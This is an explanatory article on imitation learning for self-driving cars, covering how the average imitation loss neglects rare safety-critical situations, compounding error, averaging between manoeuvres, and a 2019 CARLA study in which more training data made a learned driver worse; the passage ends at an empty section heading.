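# Average imitation accuracy, rare driving situations, and why more training data can make a learned driver worse

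## What does a car that learns by imitation try to minimise?

Imitation learning builds an automated driver from recordings of other drivers. Engineers log a vehicle's sensor readings and the driver's actions, then fit a function, nowadays a neural network, that produces similar actions from similar readings. If the network learns to stop at red lights, it learns this from the recorded drivers who stopped, not from a rule that an engineer wrote.

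The idea is decades old. Pomerleau's *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* described a network called ALVINN that learned in under five minutes to drive a modified Chevy van from a human driver's reactions. Most systems still begin with imitation. A survey by Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, divides current practice into imitation, which supplies basic competence, and further training, which refines it, for instance with rewards for safe progress.

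A car that learns by imitation is trained to minimise its average error in copying recorded driving. Most of that driving is uneventful, so a car with a low average error may still drive badly in the rare moments that matter for safety. More recordings may not help. In *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019) reported that extra hours of demonstrations could even lower performance in unfamiliar surroundings.

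### From a recorded drive to training pairs

*WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes the twenty-second driving clips that the robotaxi company Waymo released in 2025. Eight cameras film the car's surroundings ten times a second, so each clip holds about 200 moments. Alongside the images, the log contains the car's path, speed and acceleration over the previous four seconds, a coarse route instruction (straight on, left or right), and the path the car followed over the next five seconds, recorded as four points per second.

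Suppose that eight seconds into such a clip the car is coming up behind a parked van. The images, recent motion and route instruction available at that moment form the observation. The action is the path the car then took, bending left around the van. Together they make one training pair, which doesn't record why the driver moved over. The next pair, a tenth of a second later, is nearly identical.

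The action can be a control command instead of a path. *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (2016) paired single video frames with steering commands written as 1/r, where r is the radius of the turn in metres. Using 1/r avoids an infinite value on a straight road, where 1/r is zero. Other projects use the steering, throttle and brake settings. Training must produce a policy, a function that turns an observation into an action or a planned path. In the example, the policy receives the view of the van and returns a path, ideally one that bends left.

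### The average that training pushes down

Behaviour cloning is the plainest form of imitation learning. It treats the recorded pairs as a list of questions with model answers and fits a policy to them by ordinary supervised learning. Training looks for the settings θ that make this number as small as possible:

L(θ) = (1/N) × Σᵢ ℓ( π(oᵢ; θ), aᵢ )

Here N is the number of pairs in the dataset, and the i-th pair consists of an observation oᵢ and the demonstrator's action aᵢ. The policy π is a network, and θ is its weights, the adjustable numbers inside it. The policy's action for oᵢ is π(oᵢ; θ), and the function ℓ measures how far that action is from aᵢ. Σᵢ adds up the results over all the pairs, and dividing by N gives the average, L(θ), which is the imitation loss.

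Suppose the driver took a bend with a radius of 50 metres, so the recorded command is 0.02, and the policy gives 0.015. If ℓ is the absolute difference, this pair contributes 0.005 to the sum. Training software computes these differences for a small batch of pairs, shifts θ slightly in the direction that shrinks them, and repeats with the next batch. Researchers use different choices of ℓ but average it over the pairs in the same way. Some square the difference. Policies that output probabilities usually train on the log loss, which is large when the policy gave a low probability to the action the driver took.

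The formula gives every pair the same weight, 1/N, so a moment of cruising on an empty road counts exactly as much as the moment before a collision. The loss ℓ measures only distance from the demonstrator. Yang and colleagues point out that two planned paths can be equally far from the recorded one even though only one of them involves needless hard braking. *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2014) gives the example of learning to drive near the edge of a cliff. A method that scores only agreement with the expert treats all disagreements alike, and it may even learn to drive straight off the cliff if the expert is easy to imitate from then on.

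The search over θ is also limited to the functions that the chosen network can represent. A network's capacity is how complicated those functions can be. A policy that only steers in proportion to its distance from the lane centre can follow a lane, but no setting of θ will make it go around a parked van. Theoretical work often assumes that this problem does not arise. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024), for instance, assumes that some setting of θ reproduces the expert exactly. That is a strong assumption for real drivers and real cameras, though larger networks make it more plausible. Codevilla and colleagues noticed that bigger models coped better with traffic lights and moving obstacles than the small networks then common in driving research.

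### What fills the recordings

Every pair counts equally, so the average mostly reflects the kind of driving that fills most of the log, which is uneventful. *Embedding Synthetic Off-Policy Experience for Autonomous Driving via Zero-Shot Curricula* (Bronstein, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2022) reports a rough inspection by eye of a random subset of Waymo's driving data. In about half of it, the car was the only road user moving. In another quarter, other road users were moving but not necessarily close enough to affect what the car did. Another moving road user therefore clearly mattered in only about a quarter of the driving.

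Other datasets look similar. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (Wagner, Taş and colleagues, 2026) reports that driving straight and ordinary turns make up roughly 90% of manoeuvres in nuScenes, a widely used public dataset. *End to End Vehicle Lateral Control Using a Single Fisheye Camera* (2018) describes a dataset in which more than 90% of steering-wheel angles were within ten degrees of straight ahead. Turning the steering wheel ten degrees turns the road wheels by only about half a degree. A network trained on the full dataset was biased towards driving straight.

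Part of the reason is that roads are designed to make driving uneventful. Lanes, signals and priority rules keep vehicles out of each other's way, and competent drivers slow down before a difficulty becomes an emergency. Recording at a fixed rate adds to the effect, because longer events produce more data. A logger running at ten frames a second collects 1,200 pairs from a two-minute wait at a red light and 20 from a two-second swerve around a fallen ladder.

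The rest is the long tail, the many kinds of situation that are each rare but together matter for safety. Waymo's examples include a flock of birds on the road and a falling scooter. Wagner and colleagues collected examples of road closures, accidents, construction zones and bad weather. To measure how rare these situations are, Xu and colleagues ran an automatic search over 6,391,012 miles of logs. It picked out 6,888 miles, about 0.1%. Human reviewers rejected most of those as not unusual enough, which left about 0.03% of the total.

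These percentages measure different things. The 0.03% depends on Waymo's list of categories and on how strict its reviewers were, and a looser definition would put more situations in the long tail. Driving straight ahead is also not always easy, since braking for a child who runs into the road needs no steering. But by any of these measures, common situations heavily outnumber rare ones. At a share of 0.03%, a million pairs contain 300 from the long tail.

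### When the car leaves the recorded path

A distribution shift is a difference between the situations in a policy's training data and those it meets in use. *Towards learning-based planning* (Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues, 2024) describes nuPlan, a dataset of 1,282 hours of driving in four cities that excludes night-time and heavy rain. A policy trained on nuPlan would meet a distribution shift when driving at night or in heavy rain, even if it had made no mistakes.

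A policy's own mistakes also change which situations it meets. Suppose it steers a few centimetres too far to the right. The next camera image then comes from a position where the recorded drivers seldom were, so the next action is more likely to be wrong too, and after a few seconds the car may be on the verge, where no demonstrator ever drove. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) gives an upper bound on the harm. Let ε be the probability that the policy departs from the expert's action, measured in situations that the expert visits, let T be the number of steps in the drive, and let each step cost between 0 and 1. The policy's expected total cost then exceeds the expert's by at most T²ε. The bound grows with the square of T because the first mistake can come at any step and can spoil every step after it. A minute of driving at ten decisions a second has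 T = 600. If ε is one in a thousand, mistakes that didn't affect later steps would add up to 0.6 bad steps on average, whereas the bound allows 360.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) note in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that the bound is tight, meaning that in some problems the cost does grow with the square of T. It is still a worst case, and a policy that reliably steers back to the lane centre after a slip stays far below it. Foster and colleagues later proved that the excess cost grows only in proportion to T with the log loss, a deterministic expert and one policy for all time steps. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, object that such results need a kind of accuracy that is unattainable when actions vary continuously, as a steering angle does. For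 smooth, deterministic policies, they constructed problems in which the error grows exponentially with the length of the task, even though the system damps small disturbances by itself. Planning several actions at a time avoids this exponential growth in their problems, as does learning from demonstrations that are spread widely enough. They studied mathematical systems rather than cars, but the continuous actions in those systems are closer to driving.

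Compounding error is a separate problem from the imbalance between common and rare cases, although either can leave a car in a situation that it handles badly. Compounding error starts with a mistake by the policy and takes the car to places that the demonstrators avoided. It can happen on an empty road, even if the dataset contains every kind of road in equal measure. The imbalance concerns rare events such as a child running into the street, which the policy's earlier errors do not cause and perfect lane-keeping does not prevent. The log may well contain such events, but very few of them.

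Drift and rare situations also have different remedies. *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* reports that a car trained only on human driving slowly drifts off the road. The training set therefore also included images altered to look as if the car had shifted or turned out of its lane, each paired with a steering command that would bring it back within two seconds. These images teach the car to recover from drift, but they don't add rare situations, such as those involving children or fallen ladders.

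### Scoring a policy with and without letting it drive

The easier way to test a policy is open-loop evaluation, which shows it recorded observations and compares its outputs with what the human driver did. If the policy steers slightly right, the next image still comes from where the human driver was. In closed-loop evaluation, the policy drives on a road or in a simulator, and the next image comes from wherever its last action put the car. Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025) point out in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* that a deployed car deviates from the demonstrated path, and open-loop tests never check whether it can recover. The imitation loss is an open-loop score computed on the training data.

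Much closed-loop research uses CARLA, an open-source simulator of city driving. Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues introduced it in *CARLA* (2017) with two small towns, other traffic, pedestrians and a choice of weather. It remains a standard platform for developing and comparing driving systems, according to *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (2026).

### Two questions that are easy to run together

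For a fixed dataset, the policy with the lowest average loss may have to give up accuracy in rare cases, or it may do well on common and rare cases alike. Which of these happens depends partly on the policy's capacity.

A trade-off between common and rare cases would not determine whether adding recorded hours and retraining by the same method produces a worse driver. A small network might neglect rare cases at every dataset size and still improve steadily as the data grows. A network large enough to fit every recorded pair, common or rare, could get worse with more data if the new hours strengthened a misleading pattern, such as the fact that a stationary car in the log nearly always stays stationary for the next tenth of a second.

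## How can the lowest average error go with failure in rare situations?

Sort the recorded pairs into common cases and rare cases, and let p be the share that are rare. The imitation loss then splits into two parts:

L = (1 − p) × L_common + p × L_rare

L_common and L_rare are the average errors over the common and rare pairs. The split follows from arithmetic, so it holds wherever one draws the line between common and rare.

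Now compare two invented policies. Policy A has an average error of 0.10 in common cases and 2.0 in rare ones. Policy B is slightly worse in common cases, at 0.12, and much better in rare ones, at 0.5. If 1% of the pairs are rare, the two losses are:

A: 0.99 × 0.10 + 0.01 × 2.0 = 0.119

B: 0.99 × 0.12 + 0.01 × 0.5 ≈ 0.124

Training that minimises the average selects A, although B is four times better in rare cases.

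Replacing A with B raises the common error by 0.02 and lowers the rare error by 1.5. The swap lowers the average only if p × 1.5 is greater than (1 − p) × 0.02. For these two policies, p must therefore exceed 0.02/1.52, or about 1.3%. In general, a gain in rare cases lowers the average only if it is more than (1 − p)/p times as large as the loss in common cases. That ratio is 99 at p = 1% and over 3,300 at p = 0.03%, the long-tail share that Xu and colleagues arrived at for Waymo's logs.

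Some important manoeuvres are more common than that. In *RedLight-VLA*, Sudhakar, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) found hard braking in about 1.5% of the frames in a set of driving logs, and pulling away from a standstill in about 2.8%. They also tested an ordinary imitation-trained policy in scenes with a traffic light or stop line, where its planned path was on average 0.73 metres from the driver's over five seconds. This error varied about threefold by situation, from 0.34 metres when the car was stationary to 0.98 when the driver was about to slow down and 1.09 when the driver was about to speed up.

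A policy C with errors of 0.10 in common situations and 0.5 in rare ones would average 0.104, lower than both A and B, so the trade-off between A and B still needs explaining. Training may fail to produce C because the policy can't distinguish rare situations from common ones, or because the log holds too few rare examples to learn from. The loss itself can also favour bad driving, because it doesn't account for how much harm an error causes and because minimising it can average two good manoeuvres into a bad one.

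### One answer for two situations

Suppose that a policy receives what is, as far as it can tell, the same observation many times. In 99% of those moments the driver did not brake, and in 1% the driver braked at 6 m/s², which is a hard stop. The policy has to give a single number x for all of them. With squared error, the average loss is

0.99 × x² + 0.01 × (6 − x)²

and setting the derivative to zero gives x = 0.06 m/s². That is far gentler than lifting off the accelerator. With absolute error, the average loss for any x between 0 and 6 is

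0.99 × x + 0.01 × (6 − x) = 0.06 + 0.98x

which is smallest at x = 0, so the policy does not brake at all.

These are instances of a general result in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009): the mean minimises expected squared error, and the median minimises expected absolute error. When a minority of drivers brake, the mean moves at least a little, but the median does not change until they make up half of the total. If 49% of drivers had braked at 6 m/s², minimising squared error would give 2.94 m/s², while minimising absolute error would still give 0.

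Gneiting shows that absolute error can favor a constant guess over an informed forecast. He simulates an asset whose value is usually small and occasionally large. One forecaster knows the process that generates the values and always gives the true mean, while another always answers 0.05. Over 100,000 forecasts, the second has a slightly lower absolute error, 0.96 against 0.97, because a low guess is close on most days. Under squared error, the informed forecaster does much better, 5.07 against 7.61. Absolute error is still a reasonable choice for driving. Codevilla and colleagues used it in their 2019 study because earlier work had found that it tracks driving performance better than squared error.

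A policy might fail to separate the cases for two reasons. First, the observation may lack the necessary information. When a driver hears a siren and pulls over, the log pairs that action with images that look like those of any other quiet street, so a policy that only receives images can't learn when to do the same. Second, the information may be there but the network may lack the capacity to use it, as with the small network that Codevilla and colleagues found had learned mainly to stand still at traffic lights. A bigger network can fix this second problem, but it can't supply information missing from the observation.

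A policy that outputs probabilities could give braking a 1% chance instead of outputting a compromise between braking and carrying on. This represents the uncertainty more accurately, but the system still has to turn the probabilities into an action, and the most likely action is to carry on.

### Too few examples to learn from

Even if the policy can recognise a rare situation, its training data may contain very little of it. The 300 or so long-tail pairs in a million, recorded at ten pairs a second, cover about thirty seconds of driving. That is perhaps half a dozen separate events, and the pairs within each event are nearly identical.

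So few events leave a lot to chance. Suppose drivers' braking in some situation has a standard deviation of 2 m/s². The standard error of an average over n independent events is then 2/√n, which is 0.02 m/s² for 10,000 events and 1 m/s² for four. An error of 1 m/s² is large for a car closing on an obstacle. A real network can also learn from related cases, such as ordinary braking behind a slowing car, but there are too few rare examples to determine how well this works. Testing is affected too, because a set of 100,000 held-out pairs would contain only about 30 from the long tail. If most of those came from two or three events, they would be too few to tell A and B apart with much confidence.

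Bronstein and colleagues say they looked beyond a plain sample of Waymo's driving because a policy trained on everything encounters the difficult segments only a few times. To compare training with and without such segments, they scored ten-second segments of driving by how likely a collision or near miss would be. They then trained some simulated drivers on the easiest tenth and others on the same amount of data chosen at random. The drivers trained on easy segments collided in 4.15% of test segments, against 1.50% for the others, but failed to keep to their planned route slightly less often, in 1.14% of segments instead of 1.34%. Policies A and B differ in roughly the same way, although the simulated drivers learned from a mixture of behaviour cloning and a second imitation method, and their trade-off came from the choice of data, not from minimising one fixed average.

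### Distance from the driver is not danger

The imitation loss also does not account for the consequences of an error. *DriveDPO* (Shang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples. During overtaking, a path very close to the human driver's can still take the car out of its lane or into a collision, but the loss is small because the path is close. In an emergency stop, a path that runs further than the human's may take the car into the one in front, while a path that stops short is usually harmless. If each differs from the human's by one metre, the squared error is 1 for both.

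The comparison between the two invented policies changes when errors are weighted by the harm they do. Suppose a unit of error in a rare case does k times as much harm as a unit of error in a common case. At p = 1%, B is the better driver if k exceeds 1.32. At p = 0.03%, k has to exceed about 44. Failing to brake for a pedestrian is probably more than 44 times as harmful as drifting a few centimetres in an empty lane. Sudhakar and colleagues make the same complaint about hard braking, which supplies a small share of the training signal even though a missed brake is far more harmful than a slightly imperfect cruise.

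Shang and colleagues trained one network design with different targets and tested it on NAVSIM, a benchmark that simulates a planned four-second path in a recorded scene and scores it for collisions, keeping to the drivable area, progress, time to collision and comfort. The policy scored 82.5 out of 100 when its only target was similarity to the human path, and 88.8 when the target also included a safety score for each candidate path. The clearest improvement was in keeping to the drivable area, from 91.2% to 97.3%. The score for avoiding at-fault collisions barely changed, from 97.6% to 97.9%.

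Some of that gain is unsurprising, since the safety score in training and the score in the test come from the same formula. Still, the experiment shows that a policy can imitate well and be much less safe than it could be. But the human drivers' paths did contain information that the rules lacked. When the researchers dropped those paths and trained on the safety score alone, the total fell to 87.2 and avoidance of at-fault collisions fell to 95.3%.

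### Two good manoeuvres, one bad average

Suppose there is an obstacle in the middle of the road. Half of the recorded drivers pass 1.5 metres to the left of its centre (−1.5) and half pass 1.5 metres to the right (+1.5). The policy that minimises squared error outputs the mean position, 0, and drives into the obstacle. If 60% of the drivers go right, the mean moves only to +0.3, which is probably still a collision.

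Under absolute error, by contrast, an even split gives every position from −1.5 to +1.5 the same average error of 1.5 metres, so the loss does not penalise the middle more than either side. With a 60/40 split favouring the right, the median is +1.5, so the policy passes safely on that side. Ignoring the minority suppressed the hard braking, but it helps here.

*Manipulate by Seeing* (2023) reports this problem in a robot that had to push a block to a target without disturbing an obstacle in between. Half of its 100 demonstrations went left around the obstacle and half went right. The behaviour-cloning policy, trained with squared error, pushed the block straight into the obstacle. *Autoregressive End-to-End Planning with Time-Invariant Spatial Alignment and Multi-Objective Policy Refinement* (2025) describes the same problem in cars, where a planned path that lies between a left turn and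 a right turn may be unsafe or physically impossible.

Machado and Antonelo (2026) point out in *Diffusion-2BC* that a real network trained with squared error may settle on one manoeuvre instead of averaging several, which loses variety but may be perfectly safe. At junctions, the route instruction usually removes the ambiguity, but it doesn't specify which side of a fallen ladder to take. Averaging between good answers doesn't depend on rarity, and the problem would arise even in a dataset made up entirely of obstacles. It matters for unusual situations because they have two widely separated good answers more often than ordinary lane-keeping, which seldom does.

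The usual remedy is to have the policy output a probability distribution over actions. *Behavior Transformers* (2022) explains that minimising squared error is the same as fitting a single bell curve of fixed width to the drivers' actions by maximum likelihood, which means making the recorded actions as probable as possible. One bell curve can't describe drivers at −1.5 and +1.5 metres, even if its width is fitted too. The best fit has its centre at 0 and a standard deviation of 1.5 metres, so its density is about 0.16 per metre at the two positions drivers chose and 0.27 at the obstacle, where nobody went.

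With a mixture of two bell curves, each group can have its own curve. If each curve has a standard deviation of 0.2 metres and half the weight, the density is about 1.0 at the drivers' positions and almost zero at the obstacle. The log loss at those positions falls from about 1.8 to about 0, so training now favours keeping the manoeuvres separate. The car then has to follow one of the peaks, not their mean. Bronstein and colleagues trained a policy that outputs a mixture of eight such curves. Shang and colleagues used a fixed list of 8,192 candidate paths, gave each a probability, and had the car follow the most probable one.

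Diffusion models can also represent several manoeuvres. During training, the network receives recorded actions with random noise added and learns to predict the noise. To drive, it starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time until an action remains, so different starting noise can lead to a left or a right turn from the same observation. Machado and Antonelo compared this method with squared-error cloning in CARLA, on roads where the policy was not told which way to go. The squared-error policy took the same path every time and, at its best, averaged 125 units of simulator distance. Plain diffusion averaged only 52, and at some stages of training one run ended after 4.5 units while another reached 365. Adding a squared-error term during training, to help the network learn useful features from the images, raised the diffusion policy's average to 305. The ability to represent several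 manoeuvres therefore did not by itself produce a reliable driver. The test was also easier to do well on because running a red light or a stop sign did not end a run.

How often averaging causes trouble in practice is less clear than the obstacle example suggests. *Controlling Steering with Energy-Based Models* (2023) tested steering policies on three stretches of road with side roads, three times each. A policy trained with absolute error swerved towards the side road in eight of nine runs (89%), compared with four of nine (44%) for a policy that chose among discrete steering classes. The policies that swerved less did not need fewer human interventions over the whole drive. The paper's explanation is that only a small part of the drive required a choice between manoeuvres, so the test score also weights these situations by p.

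The doubts go further in robotics, where *Much Ado About Noising* (Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues, 2025) compared generative policies, which include diffusion policies, with regression policies on 28 benchmarks. When both used the same network architecture, regression did about as well on most tasks and fell behind mainly on those that needed high precision. On a difficult tool-hanging task, replacing a generative policy's sampled action with the average of 64 samples reduced success only from 80% to 76%. If the samples had been split between separate manoeuvres, averaging them should have caused far more failures.

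Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning*, likewise found few situations with several distinct good actions in standard robot benchmarks. They also proved that a generative policy can't give substantial probability to many widely separated actions if the function that turns noise into actions changes only gradually. Unless the function jumps sharply between those actions, it produces some actions in the gaps, where the obstacle may be. The study covered robot arms and simulated tasks, so the results don't settle how often drivers face such choices. They suggest that learning a distribution of actions helps less than the obstacle example implies when the demonstrations mostly agree.

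Predicting a distribution of paths also does not account for some errors being more harmful than others. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that a set of possible paths is useful only if the policy ranks the safe ones above the unsafe ones, and how often drivers chose a path is an imperfect guide to how safe it is.

### Why the trade-off is not a law

There is a strong objection to treating A against B as the normal state of affairs. Write the average loss as a sum over observations:

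L(π) = Σₒ P(o) × E[ ℓ(π(o), a) | o ]

P(o) is how often the observation o occurs. The term after it is the average error of the policy's output π(o), taken over the actions that drivers chose when they faced o. Suppose the policy can be any function. Then its output for one observation doesn't restrict its output for any other, so training can minimise each term separately. Multiplying a term by P(o) doesn't change which output minimises it, just as the x that minimises f(x) also minimises 0.0003 × f(x). The policy with the lowest average error therefore also has the lowest possible error on every observation that occurs, however rare.

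The same holds for policies that output probabilities. Datres and colleagues note that, with infinite data, training on the log loss minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the expert's and the policy's action distributions, averaged over situations. This divergence measures how much two distributions differ and is never negative, so its average can reach zero only if the policy matches the expert in every situation that has nonzero probability. In this setting C is available, and A and B are both poor fits.

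The argument is correct if the policy has unlimited capacity and unlimited data, and if its observations distinguish the cases. Training must also find the minimum, which nobody can guarantee for a large network. The trade-off therefore comes from these limits rather than from imitation itself. "Best" also means best according to ℓ. If ℓ is squared error, and half the drivers steer left around an obstacle while half steer right, the perfect minimiser averages the two and drives into it.

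How tightly the limits constrain performance depends on the system. Sudhakar and colleagues reduced one policy's error in 19 of 20 comparisons by giving braking and pulling away more weight in training, and by having the network predict the traffic light's state and the stop line's position as well as the path. In scenes with a light or stop line, overall error fell from 0.73 to 0.66 metres, and error for drivers about to slow down fell from 0.98 to 0.86 metres. The one exception was stationary cars in those scenes, where error rose by less than two millimetres. The original policy was evidently not forced to trade accuracy in common cases against accuracy in rare ones, and the extra predictions may have helped it tell those cases apart.

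Needless stops at green lights still rose from 3.2% to 3.9%, although planned paths that wrongly crossed the stop line at a red light became slightly less frequent, falling from 7.3% to 6.8%. All of these are single open-loop estimates without error bars, so the smaller differences may not be meaningful. Bronstein and colleagues found a clearer trade-off in the opposite direction, as learned drivers trained only on the hardest tenth of segments did no better, and sometimes worse, on easy ones.

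Larger models ease only some of these limits. More capacity helps a policy distinguish situations that look different in its observations, but detecting the unheard siren requires another sensor. When examples are scarce, more data helps more than a larger model, although a larger network that has already learned from other material may need fewer examples. More recording supplies more rare events unless it also lowers p enough to cancel the gain. A policy trained with squared error still averages between manoeuvres at any size, but one that outputs a distribution can avoid this, at least in principle.

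The mismatch between distance and danger wouldn't matter if a policy copied a safe driver perfectly. Real policies can't, because two careful drivers in the same position may brake half a second apart, and no single prediction matches both. It therefore matters whether the car stops too early or too late, but a loss that only measures distance penalizes both errors equally if they are the same size.

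## What did the 2019 experiment on more driving data find?

Codevilla and colleagues trained the same kind of policy on 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours of simulated driving, then tested each version in the CARLA simulator. The version trained on 10 hours drove best in most tests. Its lead over the 100-hour version was largest on empty roads, in a town and weather that were not in the training data, where it completed 91% of its trips and the 100-hour version completed 55%.

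### A hundred hours in one small town

The demonstrations came from an automated expert, a program that read the exact position of every vehicle and pedestrian from the simulator. It planned a route and followed the middle of its lane at 35 km/h, or about 15 km/h in turns. It slowed for pedestrians less than 15 metres away and stopped for those within 5 metres. It also stopped when the car ahead came within 5 metres, and at red lights, which Codevilla and colleagues had left out of their earlier training data. It never changed lanes or overtook.

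They recorded more than 400 hours of this driving, removed simulation failures, duplicates and odd cases, and kept 100 hours as CARLA100. The dataset holds 2,373 trips of one to five minutes in four kinds of weather, with 30 to 70 other vehicles and 50 to 100 pedestrians in the town. Occasionally, a disturbance pushed the steering off course for up to two seconds. They left the push out of the training data but kept the expert's correction, so the policy could learn to recover from drift.

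All the trips took place in CARLA's Town 1, which has 2.9 km of road. If the expert averaged 10 km/h including stops, which is only a guess, ten hours of driving would cover the length of the town's roads about 34 times, and a hundred hours about 345 times. The extra ninety hours added new combinations of traffic but probably no new streets.

Codevilla and colleagues hypothesized that such data may lower performance because, as recording continues, common cases (the "main mode" of the data) pile up faster than the variety grows. They wrote that nobody had clearly measured this effect before.

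### The driver and the test

The experiment's policy, CILRS, receives one camera image, the car's speed and a route instruction such as "turn left", and outputs driving controls. A 34-layer network called ResNet34 processes the image. Its starting weights came from a network already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, so it could pick out edges, textures and objects before it saw any driving.

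CILRS also has a second task of estimating the car's speed from what the image network extracts. This is meant to counter the inertia problem, a policy's tendency to stay stopped once it has stopped. Speed prediction helped considerably in some tests. On empty roads in a new town and new weather, CILRS completed 90% of its trips, compared with 66% for the same network without speed prediction.

These figures come from NoCrash, a benchmark that Codevilla and colleagues built for the study. The car makes 25 trips at each of three traffic densities, which are empty roads, regular traffic and dense traffic. The trips take place in Town 1 or Town 2, which has 1.4 km of road and never appears in the training data. The weather is one of four kinds from the training data or one of two new kinds, both wet sunsets. A trip succeeds if the car arrives within a time limit and without a collision above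 a set force. Running a red light does not end a trip unless it leads to a crash.

CILRS was a strong driver for its time. In the new town and weather, CILRS trained on 10 hours of driving completed 90% of trips on empty roads, 56% in regular traffic and 24% in dense traffic. The best earlier system in the comparison completed 57%, 32% and 14%.

### Ten hours against a hundred

Codevilla and colleagues trained CILRS four times at each dataset size, using a different random seed each time. A seed fixes the random choices in training, such as the order of the training examples. In their plots, the average success rate levelled off or fell as the amount of data increased. Training on 10 hours of data gave the best results in most scenarios, especially in dense traffic and unfamiliar conditions.

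An appendix gives exact figures for 10 and 100 hours, all as percentages of trips. A timeout is a trip in which the car neither crashed nor arrived in time.

| Test conditions | Traffic | Success, 10 hours | Success, 100 hours | Timeouts, 10 hours | Timeouts, 100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar town and weather | Empty | 97.33 | 96.33 | 1.33 | 2.33 |
| | Regular | 83.33 | 87.33 | 0.33 | 3.00 |
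| | Dense | 42.67 | 41.67 | 1.33 | 3.00 |
| New weather only | Empty | 98.67 | 98.67 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| | Regular | 77.33 | 80.00 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| | Dense | 47.33 | 38.00 | 3.33 | 1.33 |
| New town only | Empty | 66.00 | 72.33 | 12.67 | 7.67 |
| | Regular | 49.67 | 49.00 | 12.00 | 10.33 |
| | Dense | 23.00 | 21.00 | 5.33 | 9.00 |
| New town and weather | Empty | 90.67 | 55.33 | 4.00 | 42.00 |
| | Regular | 56.67 | 42.67 | 6.00 | 28.00 |
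| | Dense | 24.67 | 12.67 | 16.67 | 37.33 |

Most of the decline is in the last three rows, where the town and the weather are both new. In those rows, with the extra ninety hours of data, CILRS lost its whole lead over the best earlier system on empty roads and in dense traffic, and more than half of it in regular traffic. In the other nine rows, the only large fall is in dense traffic in new weather. Success rose by 4 points in regular traffic in familiar conditions, and by 6 points on empty roads in the new town under familiar weather, so more data did not always make the policy worse in unfamiliar places.

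In the new town and weather, the policy failed mainly by not reaching its destination in time. Timeouts on empty roads rose by 38 percentage points, slightly more than the success rate fell. Collisions fell at all three traffic densities, from 5% to 3% of trips on empty roads, from 37% to 29% in regular traffic, and from 59% to 50% in dense traffic. This is weak evidence of safer driving, because a stopped car rarely hits anything. The policy timed out on 42% of trips on empty roads, where only traffic lights give it a reason to wait, so it was either stopping unnecessarily or getting lost.

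Codevilla and colleagues also directly counted failures due to inertia, which they defined as failed trips where the car stayed still, with no throttle applied, for at least 8 seconds before the timeout. The share of such trips rose with the amount of training data. Their explanation is that a stopped car in the recordings nearly always stays stopped, so the policy learns to associate low speed with not accelerating.

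In dense traffic in new weather, collisions with other vehicles rose from 26% of trips to 34%, while timeouts went down slightly, so inertia does not explain the fall in performance there.

The contrast between familiar and unfamiliar conditions is sharper at traffic lights. On empty roads in Town 1, CILRS crossed on red at 47% of lights after 10 hours of training and at 27% after 100 hours. In the new town and weather, the rate rose from 64% to 78%. An older policy, trained without any demonstrations of stopping at red lights, ran 82% of red lights there. CILRS apparently learned a good deal about the lights in Town 1 from the extra data, but very little of it carried over to the new conditions.

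The size of the network also mattered. The small network that learned mainly to stand still at traffic lights had eight layers, a design Codevilla and colleagues had used before. It did worse with driving data from CARLA100 than with their earlier, simpler data, a difference in the kind of data rather than the amount. Adding layers helped only up to a point, and a 50-layer network did markedly worse than the 34-layer one. The researchers attributed this to overfitting, which means learning peculiarities of the training data that don't hold elsewhere.

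### Could the decline be luck?

Luck within individual trips is not enough to explain the largest gap. Each of the benchmark's three runs had 25 trips on empty roads in each of two kinds of new weather, for a total of 150 trips, and the number of successful trips fell from 136 to 83.

Luck in training is a more serious possibility. The figures in the table are averages over three runs of the benchmark, not over the four training seeds. The runs differ because the simulator does not behave identically each time. The figures seem to describe a single trained policy at each dataset size, which could have been unusually good or bad.

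To measure the effect of the seed, Codevilla and colleagues trained CILRS twelve times with everything else unchanged. Without ImageNet weights, the seed could change the success rate by 23% on empty roads, 26% in regular traffic and 42% in dense traffic. With ImageNet weights, which the policies in the table used, the figures were 4%, 12% and 38%. (They label these numbers as variances but interpret them as how far success can move.)

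On this evidence, the 12-point fall in dense traffic could easily come from the random seed, and the 14-point fall in regular traffic is only just outside the range seen across seeds. The 35-point fall on empty roads is much harder to attribute to the seed. That conclusion is less certain than it could be because the town and weather used in the seed test are not reported, and the test did not cover policies trained on 100 hours, which may vary more.

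The seed can also change how a policy fails. Codevilla and colleagues compared two policies trained on 10 hours of data that differed only in the seed. In dense traffic in the new town and weather, one often hit other vehicles, while the other crashed less but tended to stop even when there was no danger. The 10-hour and 100-hour policies in the table differ in much the same way. The plots averaged over four seeds are therefore better evidence of a decline than the table, although four seeds is a small sample when individual training runs vary this much.

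The main result reversed when policies didn't start from ImageNet weights. The highest success rates then came from 100 hours of driving data, and more data helped slightly overall, but success in dense traffic in the new town and weather was lower with 100 hours than with 50. Even the best of these policies did worse than a policy with ImageNet weights and less driving data, especially in dense traffic.

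One possible explanation is that more hours of driving help a network starting from random weights learn basic visual features. A network pretrained on ImageNet already has fairly good ones, so repetitive data helps it less and may mostly harm it. Codevilla and colleagues did not test this explanation, but they found that failures due to inertia became more common with more data even without ImageNet pretraining. The tendency to stay stopped therefore seems more robust than the fall in overall success.

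### Other experiments in CARLA

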